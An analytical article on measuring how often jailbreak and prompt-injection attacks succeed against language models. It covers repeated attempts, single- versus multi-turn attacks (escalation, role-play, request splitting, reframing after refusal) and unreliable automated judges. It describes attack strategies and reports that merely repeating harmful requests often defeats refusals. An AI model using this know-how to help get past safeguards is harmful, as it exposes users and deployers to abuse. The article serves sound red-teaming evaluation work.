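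Any vendor can run a baseline test by sending the plain request, with no attack, as many times as it sends the attack. In a study of 17 jailbreak methods, each method got about 50 attempts per goal, but each plain request was sent only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, they scored 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%.

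That result is weaker because the team used a somewhat different judge from the original study and set the temperature to 2.0, which is unusually random. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They asked 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A single attempt at each request had never succeeded. With 100 attempts, the ASR was 50% according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

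Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may be much less likely to comply when a request is repeated. The comparison is still necessary for any model. If a vendor reports that its attack reaches 80% of goals in 50 attempts, the baseline rate should also come from 50 attempts. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much more the attack achieves than repeating the request would.

Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as successes. If those errors are independent, the vendor will report an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts at each goal. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a judge that checked only for refusal phrases gave the plain requests an ASR of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies as successes.

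### Does the attack work twice?

Best-of-k counts a goal that the attack achieved once in 50 attempts the same as one it achieved all 50 times. For judging whether an attack is reliable, it makes more sense to count only the goals it achieves on every attempt. If the attack succeeds with probability p each time, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. Even at 95% per attempt, the chance of ten successes in a row is 60%.

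In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues studied repeatability using four kinds of attack on five open models. They write in their summary that ASR drops by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak prompt has to succeed more than once. This overstates their findings in two ways.

The detailed results show a smaller drop in ASR, of 12 to 24 points, when the team required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. The body of the paper also reports separate gains of up to 30 points in later tests when testers admitted only prompts that had already passed ten checks in a row.

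When the team set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, and ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. So the experiment mainly measured inconsistency in the judge's verdicts, and it is weak evidence that the attacks themselves stop working on a second try. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper mentions 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

The finding still gives buyers a reason to distrust a rate that is based on one verdict per reply from a judge with random settings. To learn whether an attack is repeatable, a vendor should send the same prompt again and score the new replies with a judge that gives consistent verdicts.

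### Early stopping and the cost of a success

Many attack tools stop working on a goal as soon as they reach it. This saves money and doesn't change the best-of-k ASR, provided that stopping is the only difference, but it distorts the success rate per attempt. Suppose a tool has up to ten attempts at each of two goals, an easy one where each attempt has a 50% chance of success and an impossible one. If the tool makes all 20 attempts, it will succeed about five times, or 25%. If it stops working on a goal after the first success, it will make about two attempts at the easy goal and ten at the impossible one, for about one success in 12 attempts, or 8%. The success rate per attempt falls, although the chatbot hasn't changed, because a smaller share of the attempts goes to the easy goal.

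Promptfoo recommends publishing, along with k, the typical number of attempts to reach a goal, the number needed in the slowest 5% of cases, and the cost per success. Suppose two vendors each reach 60 of 200 goals with up to 50 attempts per goal, at two cents an attempt. One always makes all 50 attempts, so it spends $200, or $3.33 per goal reached. The other stops when it reaches a goal, after five attempts on average, so it spends $146, or $2.43 per goal reached, with nearly all of the money going to the 140 goals it doesn't reach.

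A vendor can make an attack look faster by leaving out the goals on which it never succeeded. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median number of attempts to first success, but only for goals the attack achieved at least once. "Typically succeeds within five attempts" would fairly describe the second vendor's successes but would be very misleading about its whole test, since the attack failed all 50 attempts on 70% of goals.

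The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort when most of the work happens beforehand. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, one attack sent a single final message per goal, which looks like a one-shot test, but writing that message took 250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidates in each. Another attack got up to 25 replies from the target but needed no such search. To estimate what an attack would cost a criminal, a buyer needs to count all the spending, including on any other models the attack uses.

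### Current practice

Some developers now publish ASRs at several values of k. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, and it covers 28 scenarios using 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. The ASR for Opus 5 was 0.2% at 1 attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

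Anthropic describes Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked as Opus 5. That ratio is right for 15 attempts, but for one attempt the rounded figures give a ratio of about 15. The set-ups also differed, since Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some.

Anthropic also points out that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Readers should normally reject comparisons between different values of k, but this one ranks the two models correctly. More attempts can only raise Sol's rate, so its ASR would still be higher if both models faced 15. If the rate after 15 attempts had been the higher one, the ranking would be unclear, because the extra 14 attempts could account for the whole difference.

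Older figures can linger after the testers have replaced them. For example, VentureBeat gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt and 63% at 100. The Decoder reported the same two rates from a Gray Swan benchmark, along with 33.6% at ten attempts. Anthropic later gave 16.5% at 100 attempts for the same model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, after the two companies had corrected grading errors. The newer figure covers only instructions planted by third parties. The number of attempts can't explain the gap between 63% and 16.5%, since both figures allow 100.

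### Match the number of attempts to the attacker

Best-of-k is the right measure when an attacker can easily keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Someone who obtains another customer's bank records after 80 failed messages has still succeeded. Feng and colleagues argue that ASR over many attempts represents real risk better than one-shot ASR, because attackers can automate their attempts and run them in parallel.

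Anthropic, which publishes 200-attempt results, calls this kind of test "a deliberately permissive threat model". Attackers in the test can practise on the exact scenarios it uses. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and every failed attempt makes them more likely to be detected.

Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends on the product. A public chatbot with no login gives an attacker almost unlimited attempts. A bank that suspends a customer after ten suspicious messages is closer to best-of-10, although an attacker with several stolen accounts gets ten attempts from each. Buyers should work out how many attempts their system allows and ask for the ASR at that number. They should also ask whether these are separate messages or turns in one conversation, since multi-turn attacks need separate treatment.

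One-shot ASR is the better measure when each target encounters the attack once. For example, an attacker might plant instructions on a public web page and wait for other people's agents to read it. If 100,000 agents do, a one-shot ASR of 0.2% means about 200 hijacked agents, and the best-of-15 figure is irrelevant to that estimate. The vendor should use the one-shot ASR of its strongest attack rather than the average over all its attacks, because an attacker can test many versions privately and publish only the best one.

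## Separate single-turn results from multi-turn results

A single-turn attack consists of one message, while a multi-turn attack lets the attacker read a refusal and write again. Multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs) are often much higher, so one vendor's multi-turn ASR is not directly comparable to another's single-turn ASR. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the conversation itself.

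### What the attacker gains by continuing

Each further message makes the model produce another reply, which gives the attack another chance to succeed. A refusal may also show the attacker which part of the request triggered it. Earlier messages stay in the conversation, so a request that the model would refuse as a first message may look like the next step in a task it has already accepted.

Only the last of these advantages requires one continuous conversation. An attacker can collect more replies and learn from refusals by opening a new chat for each attempt.

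Cisco sorts its multi-turn strategies into five classes: gradual escalation, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, role-play, deliberate ambiguity, and reframing a request after a refusal. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, argued for such tests in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* on the grounds that "real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal."

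### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In their May 2026 study, Conley and Chang report 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. ASRs ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% per prompt in single-turn tests and from 7.89% to 88.30% per attack in multi-turn tests. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
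|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The models rank very differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn ASR of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn ASR. GPT-5.4 was within a point of Claude Opus 4.5 on single-turn ASR, but its multi-turn ASR was more than twice as high, and nine models had a lower one. A buyer choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite would pick Gemini based on single-turn ASR but Nova based on multi-turn ASR.

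ASR varied less by strategy than by model. Across all the models, it ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each class of strategy, the ASRs of the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Cisco's public leaderboard combines single-turn and multi-turn results into one score. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced it, explain that the score gives equal weight to a model's resistance in each kind of test, where resistance is 100 minus the ASR. On the May figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54.3 and Nova Lite 53.8, even though the two models have nearly opposite weaknesses. For a tool that accepts one message and then closes, such as a form that summarises complaints, only the single-turn results matter, and Gemini's are far better.

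An attacker in a chat can use single-turn or multi-turn attacks and will use whichever works. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% is less reassuring than it looks, because the same attacker can also use the prompts that succeeded 34.05% of the time. Chatbot buyers should look at the worse of the two figures, and they can see both by opening a model's entry on the leaderboard.

### What Cisco's gap can't isolate

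Conley and Chang call their evaluation "paired" because every model faced both tests, but the tests may not have used the same goals. The method section describes a fixed set of single-turn prompts and a separate set of multi-turn attacks, sorted by different labels, and never states that they share goals or a judge. The success labels they inherited are also stored in separate fields for single-turn and multi-turn records. Cisco's blog post on the study says that each model faced "the same harness" and "the same prompt banks", which supports comparing models within one column of the table, but not subtracting one column from the other to find the effect of extra turns.

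The Amazon results are good evidence that the single-turn and multi-turn tests differed in more than the number of turns. If the only change had been permission to continue, an attacker could have sent the same opening message and continued only if it failed. As long as a harmful reply at any point counted as a success, the multi-turn ASR could not have been lower, apart from random variation. But it was 26 to 35 points lower for three models, which is far too much for chance. Cisco chose its single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates, so the Nova models may be unusually weak against those prompts. If differences between the prompt sets can lower one model's multi-turn ASR that much, they may also account for part of another model's rise.

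The multi-turn figures are also less precise than 6,986 attacks would suggest. Each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations, or 4.8 per conversation. Those numbers would fit a design in which each "conversation" is one goal tried with five strategies, but that is only an inference from the arithmetic. Either way, attacks in one conversation are likely to succeed or fail together, and Cisco's margins of error treat them as independent. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample:

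effective number of attacks = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of attacks, m is the number per conversation, and ρ measures how similar the results within a conversation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Cisco didn't publish ρ, but the margin of error for GPT-5.4's 24.68% is about ±3.9 points if ρ is 0, ±6.7 if it is 0.5, and ±8.6 if it is 1.

Gaps of 26 or 55 points easily survive this correction, but the finer rankings don't. Six models, from Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.16% to Claude Haiku 4.5 at 13.53%, are too close to rank even if every attack were independent.

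### The earlier study of open-weight models

Cisco had published a more uniform result six months earlier. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all eight did worse in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. The average ASR was 64.21% for multi-turn attacks and 13.11% for single-turn attacks. Multi-turn ASRs ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2.

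The summary lists the increase as "2x to 10x", but the increase in the study's table ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

The study's two tests used different material. For the single-turn test, Chang and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts at random from a private database. For the multi-turn test, they defined 96 goals and applied five strategies to each. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both to write the multi-turn attacks and to score the replies.

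The number of trials is also puzzling. The study reports 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 12 for each strategy on each model. But its ASR of 94.78% for one strategy against Mistral Large-2 requires at least 115 trials. Either 499 isn't the full total or the rates count something other than conversations. Readers can check any percentage published to two decimal places in the same way, by finding the smallest number of trials that could produce it.

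In its blog post, Cisco concludes from the two studies that weakness to multi-turn attacks is a structural property of current leading models. It then recommends protection outside the model and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The conclusion may be correct, but the three Amazon models don't fit the pattern, and neither study separates the effect of conversation from that of different goals and additional tries.

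### A distinct weakness, or more tries?

The invented bank chatbot shows how to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra attempts. One attempt per goal reached 9% of the goals, and five separate attempts per goal reached 30%. Suppose a conversation with five attacker messages per goal reached 40%. A vendor that compared the 40% with the 9% would credit conversation with 31 percentage points, but 21 of those came from getting five replies instead of one. Only the other 10 would show an advantage over sending the same prompt five times.

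Published comparisons often leave out the success rate for repeated single-turn attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports an ASR of 86% with five turns against 35% with one, and attributes the rise to the attacker's ability to adapt. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That figure is an upper limit because some goals are harder than others, so adaptation may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from the two published rates.

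Cisco's results have the same problem. Ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-turn rate of 2.74% would succeed on at most 24% of goals, almost exactly its multi-turn rate of 24.68%. This is only a rough check, because the goals may differ and the May study doesn't give the number of turns per attack. But it shows that the ninefold increase Cisco highlights isn't by itself evidence of a new kind of weakness.

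Random variation also makes single-turn and multi-turn results harder to compare. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an early comparison of the two formats, ran each prompt only once and acknowledges that this variation could affect the size of the gap it found.

Some experiments come closer to a fair test, and in two of them extra turns add little. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small attacker model to write either one message or two, and tested both versions on 574 harmful outputs. The one-message attacker did much better against four of the five targets, by 89.1% to 28.3% on the largest. The two were nearly equal on the fifth.

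That result may reflect the training more than the targets. Huang and colleagues suggest that with two messages, it is harder to determine during training which one deserved the credit. The two-message attacker won against all five targets on a different task, which was to get a model to violate preferences the user had stated earlier. The targets were also fairly small open models.

In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacking AI agent tries to talk another agent into misusing its tools. During training on the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% when it could send only one, longer message, and at 77.4% when it had up to three turns. A four-point difference between two training peaks is weak evidence that extra turns help.

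Other results suggest that models have a distinct weakness to multi-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful intents, with one attempt each, and finds higher ASRs for the multi-turn versions. Unlike Cisco's studies, it controls for the attacker's goals, but a separate tool wrote the single-turn prompts, and a multi-turn attempt still gets more replies than a single-turn one.

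*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, provides the clearest case. It counts the transfers that an agent made without permission. Attacks built on forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn tests and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn tests. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because an attacker would need more than a hundred independent single-turn tries per test to match the multi-turn rate. The other five categories listed had nine successes in about 34,500 single-turn tests and 18 in about 32,700 multi-turn tests. The 112 successes also came from one cluster of similar sessions. Conversation therefore helped one technique a lot and the others hardly at all, which an overall ratio of multi-turn to single-turn ASR would have hidden.

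*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of the attacker's messages from a successful conversation were enough to get the same result in a new one. The attacker may still have needed the other messages to discover which ones worked. Part of the value of the extra turns is therefore in finding messages that work, which an attacker could do in advance.

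None of these experiments compares a conversation with the same number of fresh single-turn attempts, using the same goals and judge. Until someone runs that test on current commercial models, Cisco's multi-turn ASRs are best read as the results of a harder and longer test. They support its advice to test models both ways, but they don't establish how much of the added risk comes from conversation rather than from extra attempts. This affects which defense a buyer should choose. A limit on messages per account restrains an attacker who relies on repetition, while a guardrail that checks the whole conversation is more useful against one who builds up a misleading history.

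### Comparing one multi-turn rate with another

Two multi-turn ASRs may not be comparable either. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 exchanges per request, then with at most ten and no restarts. Three of the attacks lost between 12 and 36 percentage points, depending on the target. On GPT-5, one fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while an attack based on gradual escalation stayed at about 24%. When three judges also had to agree, the first attack fell to 11.3%, below gradual escalation at 18.3%.

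The turn limit also affects the ASR on newer models. Wei and colleagues ran one attack for five turns, then continued the failed conversations for up to five more. The ASR rose from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Turn counts, like attempt counts, look lower when they leave out failures. In *PsychoPass* (2026), 69.6% of a set of gradual-escalation attacks succeeded, taking 3.3 turns on average. Every failed attack used all eight turns allowed. With failures included, the attacker sent about 6.8 messages per success.

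A multi-turn success rate also depends on which replies are counted. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) explains that the standard method judges only the last reply and treats the whole conversation as one attempt. A tester can instead count a success if any reply was harmful, which gives an eight-turn attack eight chances. The best-of-k formula can't convert one rate into the other, because each turn depends on the turns before it.

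*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI safety testing, avoids comparing published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their goals, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts a new conversation, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the safety system, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

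Buyers should add the attacker model to that list, since it writes every message after the first refusal. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Cisco's testing product would add a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the open-weight study used. If Cisco's published rates rise after such a change, the cause may be the stronger attacker rather than weaker target models.

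An attacker's budget can also be measured in money, which works for both long conversations and repeated single messages. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of making a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried.

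## Check who or what decided that an attack succeeded

Cisco, SPLX and CrowdStrike all published percentages without explaining how they decided which attacks succeeded. The judge, meaning the person, rule or model that makes this decision, can change an attack success rate (ASR) as much as the number of attempts can. A reader needs to know what kind of judge a vendor used, what it counted as a success, and how often it was wrong about replies like those in the test.

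### Four kinds of judge

A keyword rule searches each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it can mistake refusals for successes and successes for refusals. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not". With that list, a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a refusal if it contains the word "never".

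*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. Someone asked a model for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model replied with a warning to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the rule counted it as a successful jailbreak. Other rules look for signs of compliance instead. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

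A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark replies as harmful or harmless. Two common ones are Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier released with HarmBench, an academic jailbreak benchmark. A classifier can only recognise the kinds of harm its developers planned for. OpenAI's Moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and in Wan and colleagues' test it missed 35 successful attacks, 23 of which were requests for misinformation.

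The third kind of judge is a general chat model with written grading instructions, called a rubric. A rubric can be a single instruction to give a harm score from 1 to 5, or it can have several steps. Under StrongREJECT's rubric, the judge first decides whether the target model refused, then rates how specific and convincing its answer was. JADES, a newer method, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

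Researchers usually check the other three kinds of judge against people, who are slower and more expensive and sometimes disagree. People also can't judge claims about subjects they don't know. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who knows how to program can tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

To judge whether attacks succeeded, 39 of the 76 academic red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used trained classifiers, 35 used general models, 14 used keyword rules and 13 used people, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

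### From "did not refuse" to "gave usable help"

An example from Wan and colleagues shows how much the criterion matters. An attacker asks a model to write fake news, and the model replies with a plainly joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story isn't true.

| Criterion | Verdict on the joke |
|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | Success |
| The reply contains a listed kind of harmful content | Depends on whether the list includes misinformation |
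| The model did what the attacker asked | Arguable: it wrote fake news, but as a parody |
| The reply could plausibly cause harm | Failure |

Two red-teaming vendors would report different ASRs from identical replies if one used the first criterion and the other used the last. Neither criterion suits every buyer. A bank might reasonably count the joke as a failure of its chatbot because it doesn't want jokes about other companies published under its name, but a government agency worried about disinformation wouldn't count it as one.

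The right criterion also depends on the request. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies by hand, they counted steps towards a weapon as a success for the attacker even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce, they marked the attack as a failure.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, uses one of the stricter published criteria for a successful attack. A reply must give specific, actionable guidance and serve the attacker's original goal. For highly technical requests, it must also be detailed enough for an expert to assess. Whether the reply opens with an apology or with "Sure" doesn't decide the result. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the instructions were accurate, so a success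 under this criterion doesn't show that the reply could cause real-world harm.

Success is easier to define for AI agents because their actions leave a record. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the record shows the effect the attacker wanted, not just that the agent read the malicious instructions.

If a judge gives scores, someone also has to choose the lowest score that counts as a success. One of the judges in Wan and colleagues' study scored replies from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

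### How a judge's mistakes change the ASR

Even after a vendor has set its criterion, its judge can misapply it. Let α be the true success rate, the share of replies that meet the criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it marks as successes.

The reported successes come from two groups. Real successes make up a share α of all replies, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the ASR that the vendor should expect to report, on average:

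expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two imaginary systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. The table applies the judge's error rates, calculated from those figures, to 1,000 replies from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
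| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes marked as successes | 380 (TPR 76%) | 450 (TPR 90%) |
| Real failures marked as successes | 80 (FPR 16%) | 150 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

False positives inflate an ASR and missed successes deflate it. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 attacks on each of two systems. On system A, it misses 120 successes and counts 80 failures as successes, so the ASR is four points too low. On system B, it misses 50 successes and counts 150 failures as successes, so the ASR is ten points too high. A vendor could truthfully advertise 80% judge accuracy on both systems and still report a 14-point difference between them when their true ASRs are the same.

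False positives inflate ASR most when attacks rarely work. Suppose a judge catches 95% of real successes and has an FPR of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 replies are real successes, the judge will correctly mark 95 of them as successes, but it will also mark 495 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The vendor will report an ASR of 5.9% instead of 1%, and 84% of the successes it reports will be false positives. Keyword scorers can be much worse. *Agentic Security* estimates that the ones supplied with most red-teaming tools have a TPR of about 90% and an FPR of about 30%. With those error rates, a true ASR of 5% would be reported as 33%.

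Missed successes matter most when attacks usually work. With system A's judge, a true rate of 90% becomes a reported 70%.

### Undoing the mistakes

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A, that gives (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 50%. For system B, it gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), which is also 50%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. A vendor has to estimate both error rates from a sample of replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this and adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

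The correction can't make up for a judge that is poor at telling successful attacks from failed ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close together. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, each percentage point of random error in the measured attack success rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about which attacks worked.

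The error rates also have to come from the same target and the same attack as the ASR. If a vendor measured its judge's error rates only on system A and used them to correct both results, system A would still come out at 50%, but system B would come out at (60 − 16) ÷ 60, or 73%. The correction would widen the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23. If the vendor used error rates measured only on system B, system A would come out at 27%.

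Judges make different mistakes on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe reply for harmful compliance, but rarely made that mistake on other models. In the same experiment, a rule-based judge gave one attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the two models' ranking.

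A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make the model ramble in ways that judges mistake for harmful answers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels. On automated attacks, GPT-4o missed no harmful replies but wrongly flagged some harmless ones. On conversations written by human attackers, it missed some real successes. A vendor that checked this judge only on automated attacks would have underestimated the human attackers' success rate.

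### Four judges, one set of replies

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 replies from a set that HarmBench's creators had built to check their classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and the majority considered 270 of them harmful, a true rate of 45%. Gao reports each judge's recall (another name for TPR) and precision (the share of the successes it marked that were real). Combined with the count of 270 harmful replies, these figures give the ASR each judge would have produced.

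| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, general model | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, general model | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier made the attack success rate (ASR) look too high, and the three general models made it look too low. A vendor that scored its tests with Qwen2.5-3B could report an ASR of 3% even if its guardrail blocked nothing.

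Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%. As Gao acknowledges, it fails for the general models because it removes false positives but doesn't add back missed successes. Qwen2.5-7B's rate would stay at about 8%.

The experiment probably understates how well general models can do. The three it tested were small, and Gao didn't tune the prompt, while the classifier judged replies that its own creators had collected. The results show that an unchecked general model can miss nearly everything, but they are weak evidence of how well a large current model would do with a good rubric.

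Davis and colleagues found an even wider spread for one attack on a small open model. They used three general models as judges, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and asked each the same yes-or-no question about whether the reply complied with the request. The reported ASR was 6% with one judge, 10% with another and 88% with the third. But each judge also guided the attack while it ran, so the three rates come from three different runs, and part of the 82-point spread may reflect real differences in how well the attack worked.

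Wan and colleagues avoided that problem by giving eight judges the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One author also labelled every reply and found 48 successes. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, most of which were clear failures. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes, so the judges disagreed about most of the replies that should count towards the success rate.

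Human labelers found that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference too small to mean anything. OpenAI's Moderation tool gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, because it missed many of Llama 3's replies to misinformation requests. A vendor could have made either model look more resistant to the attack by choosing between these two automated judges. The gap between the classifier's two rates could still be due to chance, given how many comparisons the study made.

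### One judge, different replies

In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested four trained classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as bullet points, news and stories without changing the content. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

The classifiers were less consistent. Rewriting the replies as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it missed, from 0.12 to 0.36. That increase was the largest in the experiment and amounts to 12 more missed replies out of 50. The classifier marked 55 of the 100 original replies as harmful but only 39 of the stories, so the ASR would have dropped 16 points because of style alone. Rewriting the replies as bullet points slightly improved the performance of all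 four classifiers. The sample is small, but the finding matters because role-play attacks often produce stories, and a judge with this weakness would make those attacks look less effective than they are.

The table compares the HarmBench classifier's results in three of these studies.

| Replies scored | Accuracy | Real successes missed | Failures marked as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao: 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 90% | 3% | 16% |
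| Eiras and colleagues: 100 originals | 83% | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues: the same 100 as stories | 75% | 36% | 14% |
| Wan and colleagues: 1,040 from two Llama models | 97% | 44% | 0.6% |

The classifier was most accurate where it missed the most successful attacks. In Wan and colleagues' test, a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have been 95% accurate, because nearly all the replies were failures. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor that states only its judge's accuracy.

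*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the harshest results. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both as plain requests and with four kinds of attack. A trained version of StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of the ones it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and paid annotators who had passed a quiz labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

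People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. The paper gives these counts but swaps the two percentages. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

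People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as successful attacks, so these numbers don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The sample left out the easy refusals that make up most of a normal red-teaming run, and it included many harmless replies that StrongREJECT had misjudged and other judges were likely to misjudge too. The labels also can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had passed as safe.

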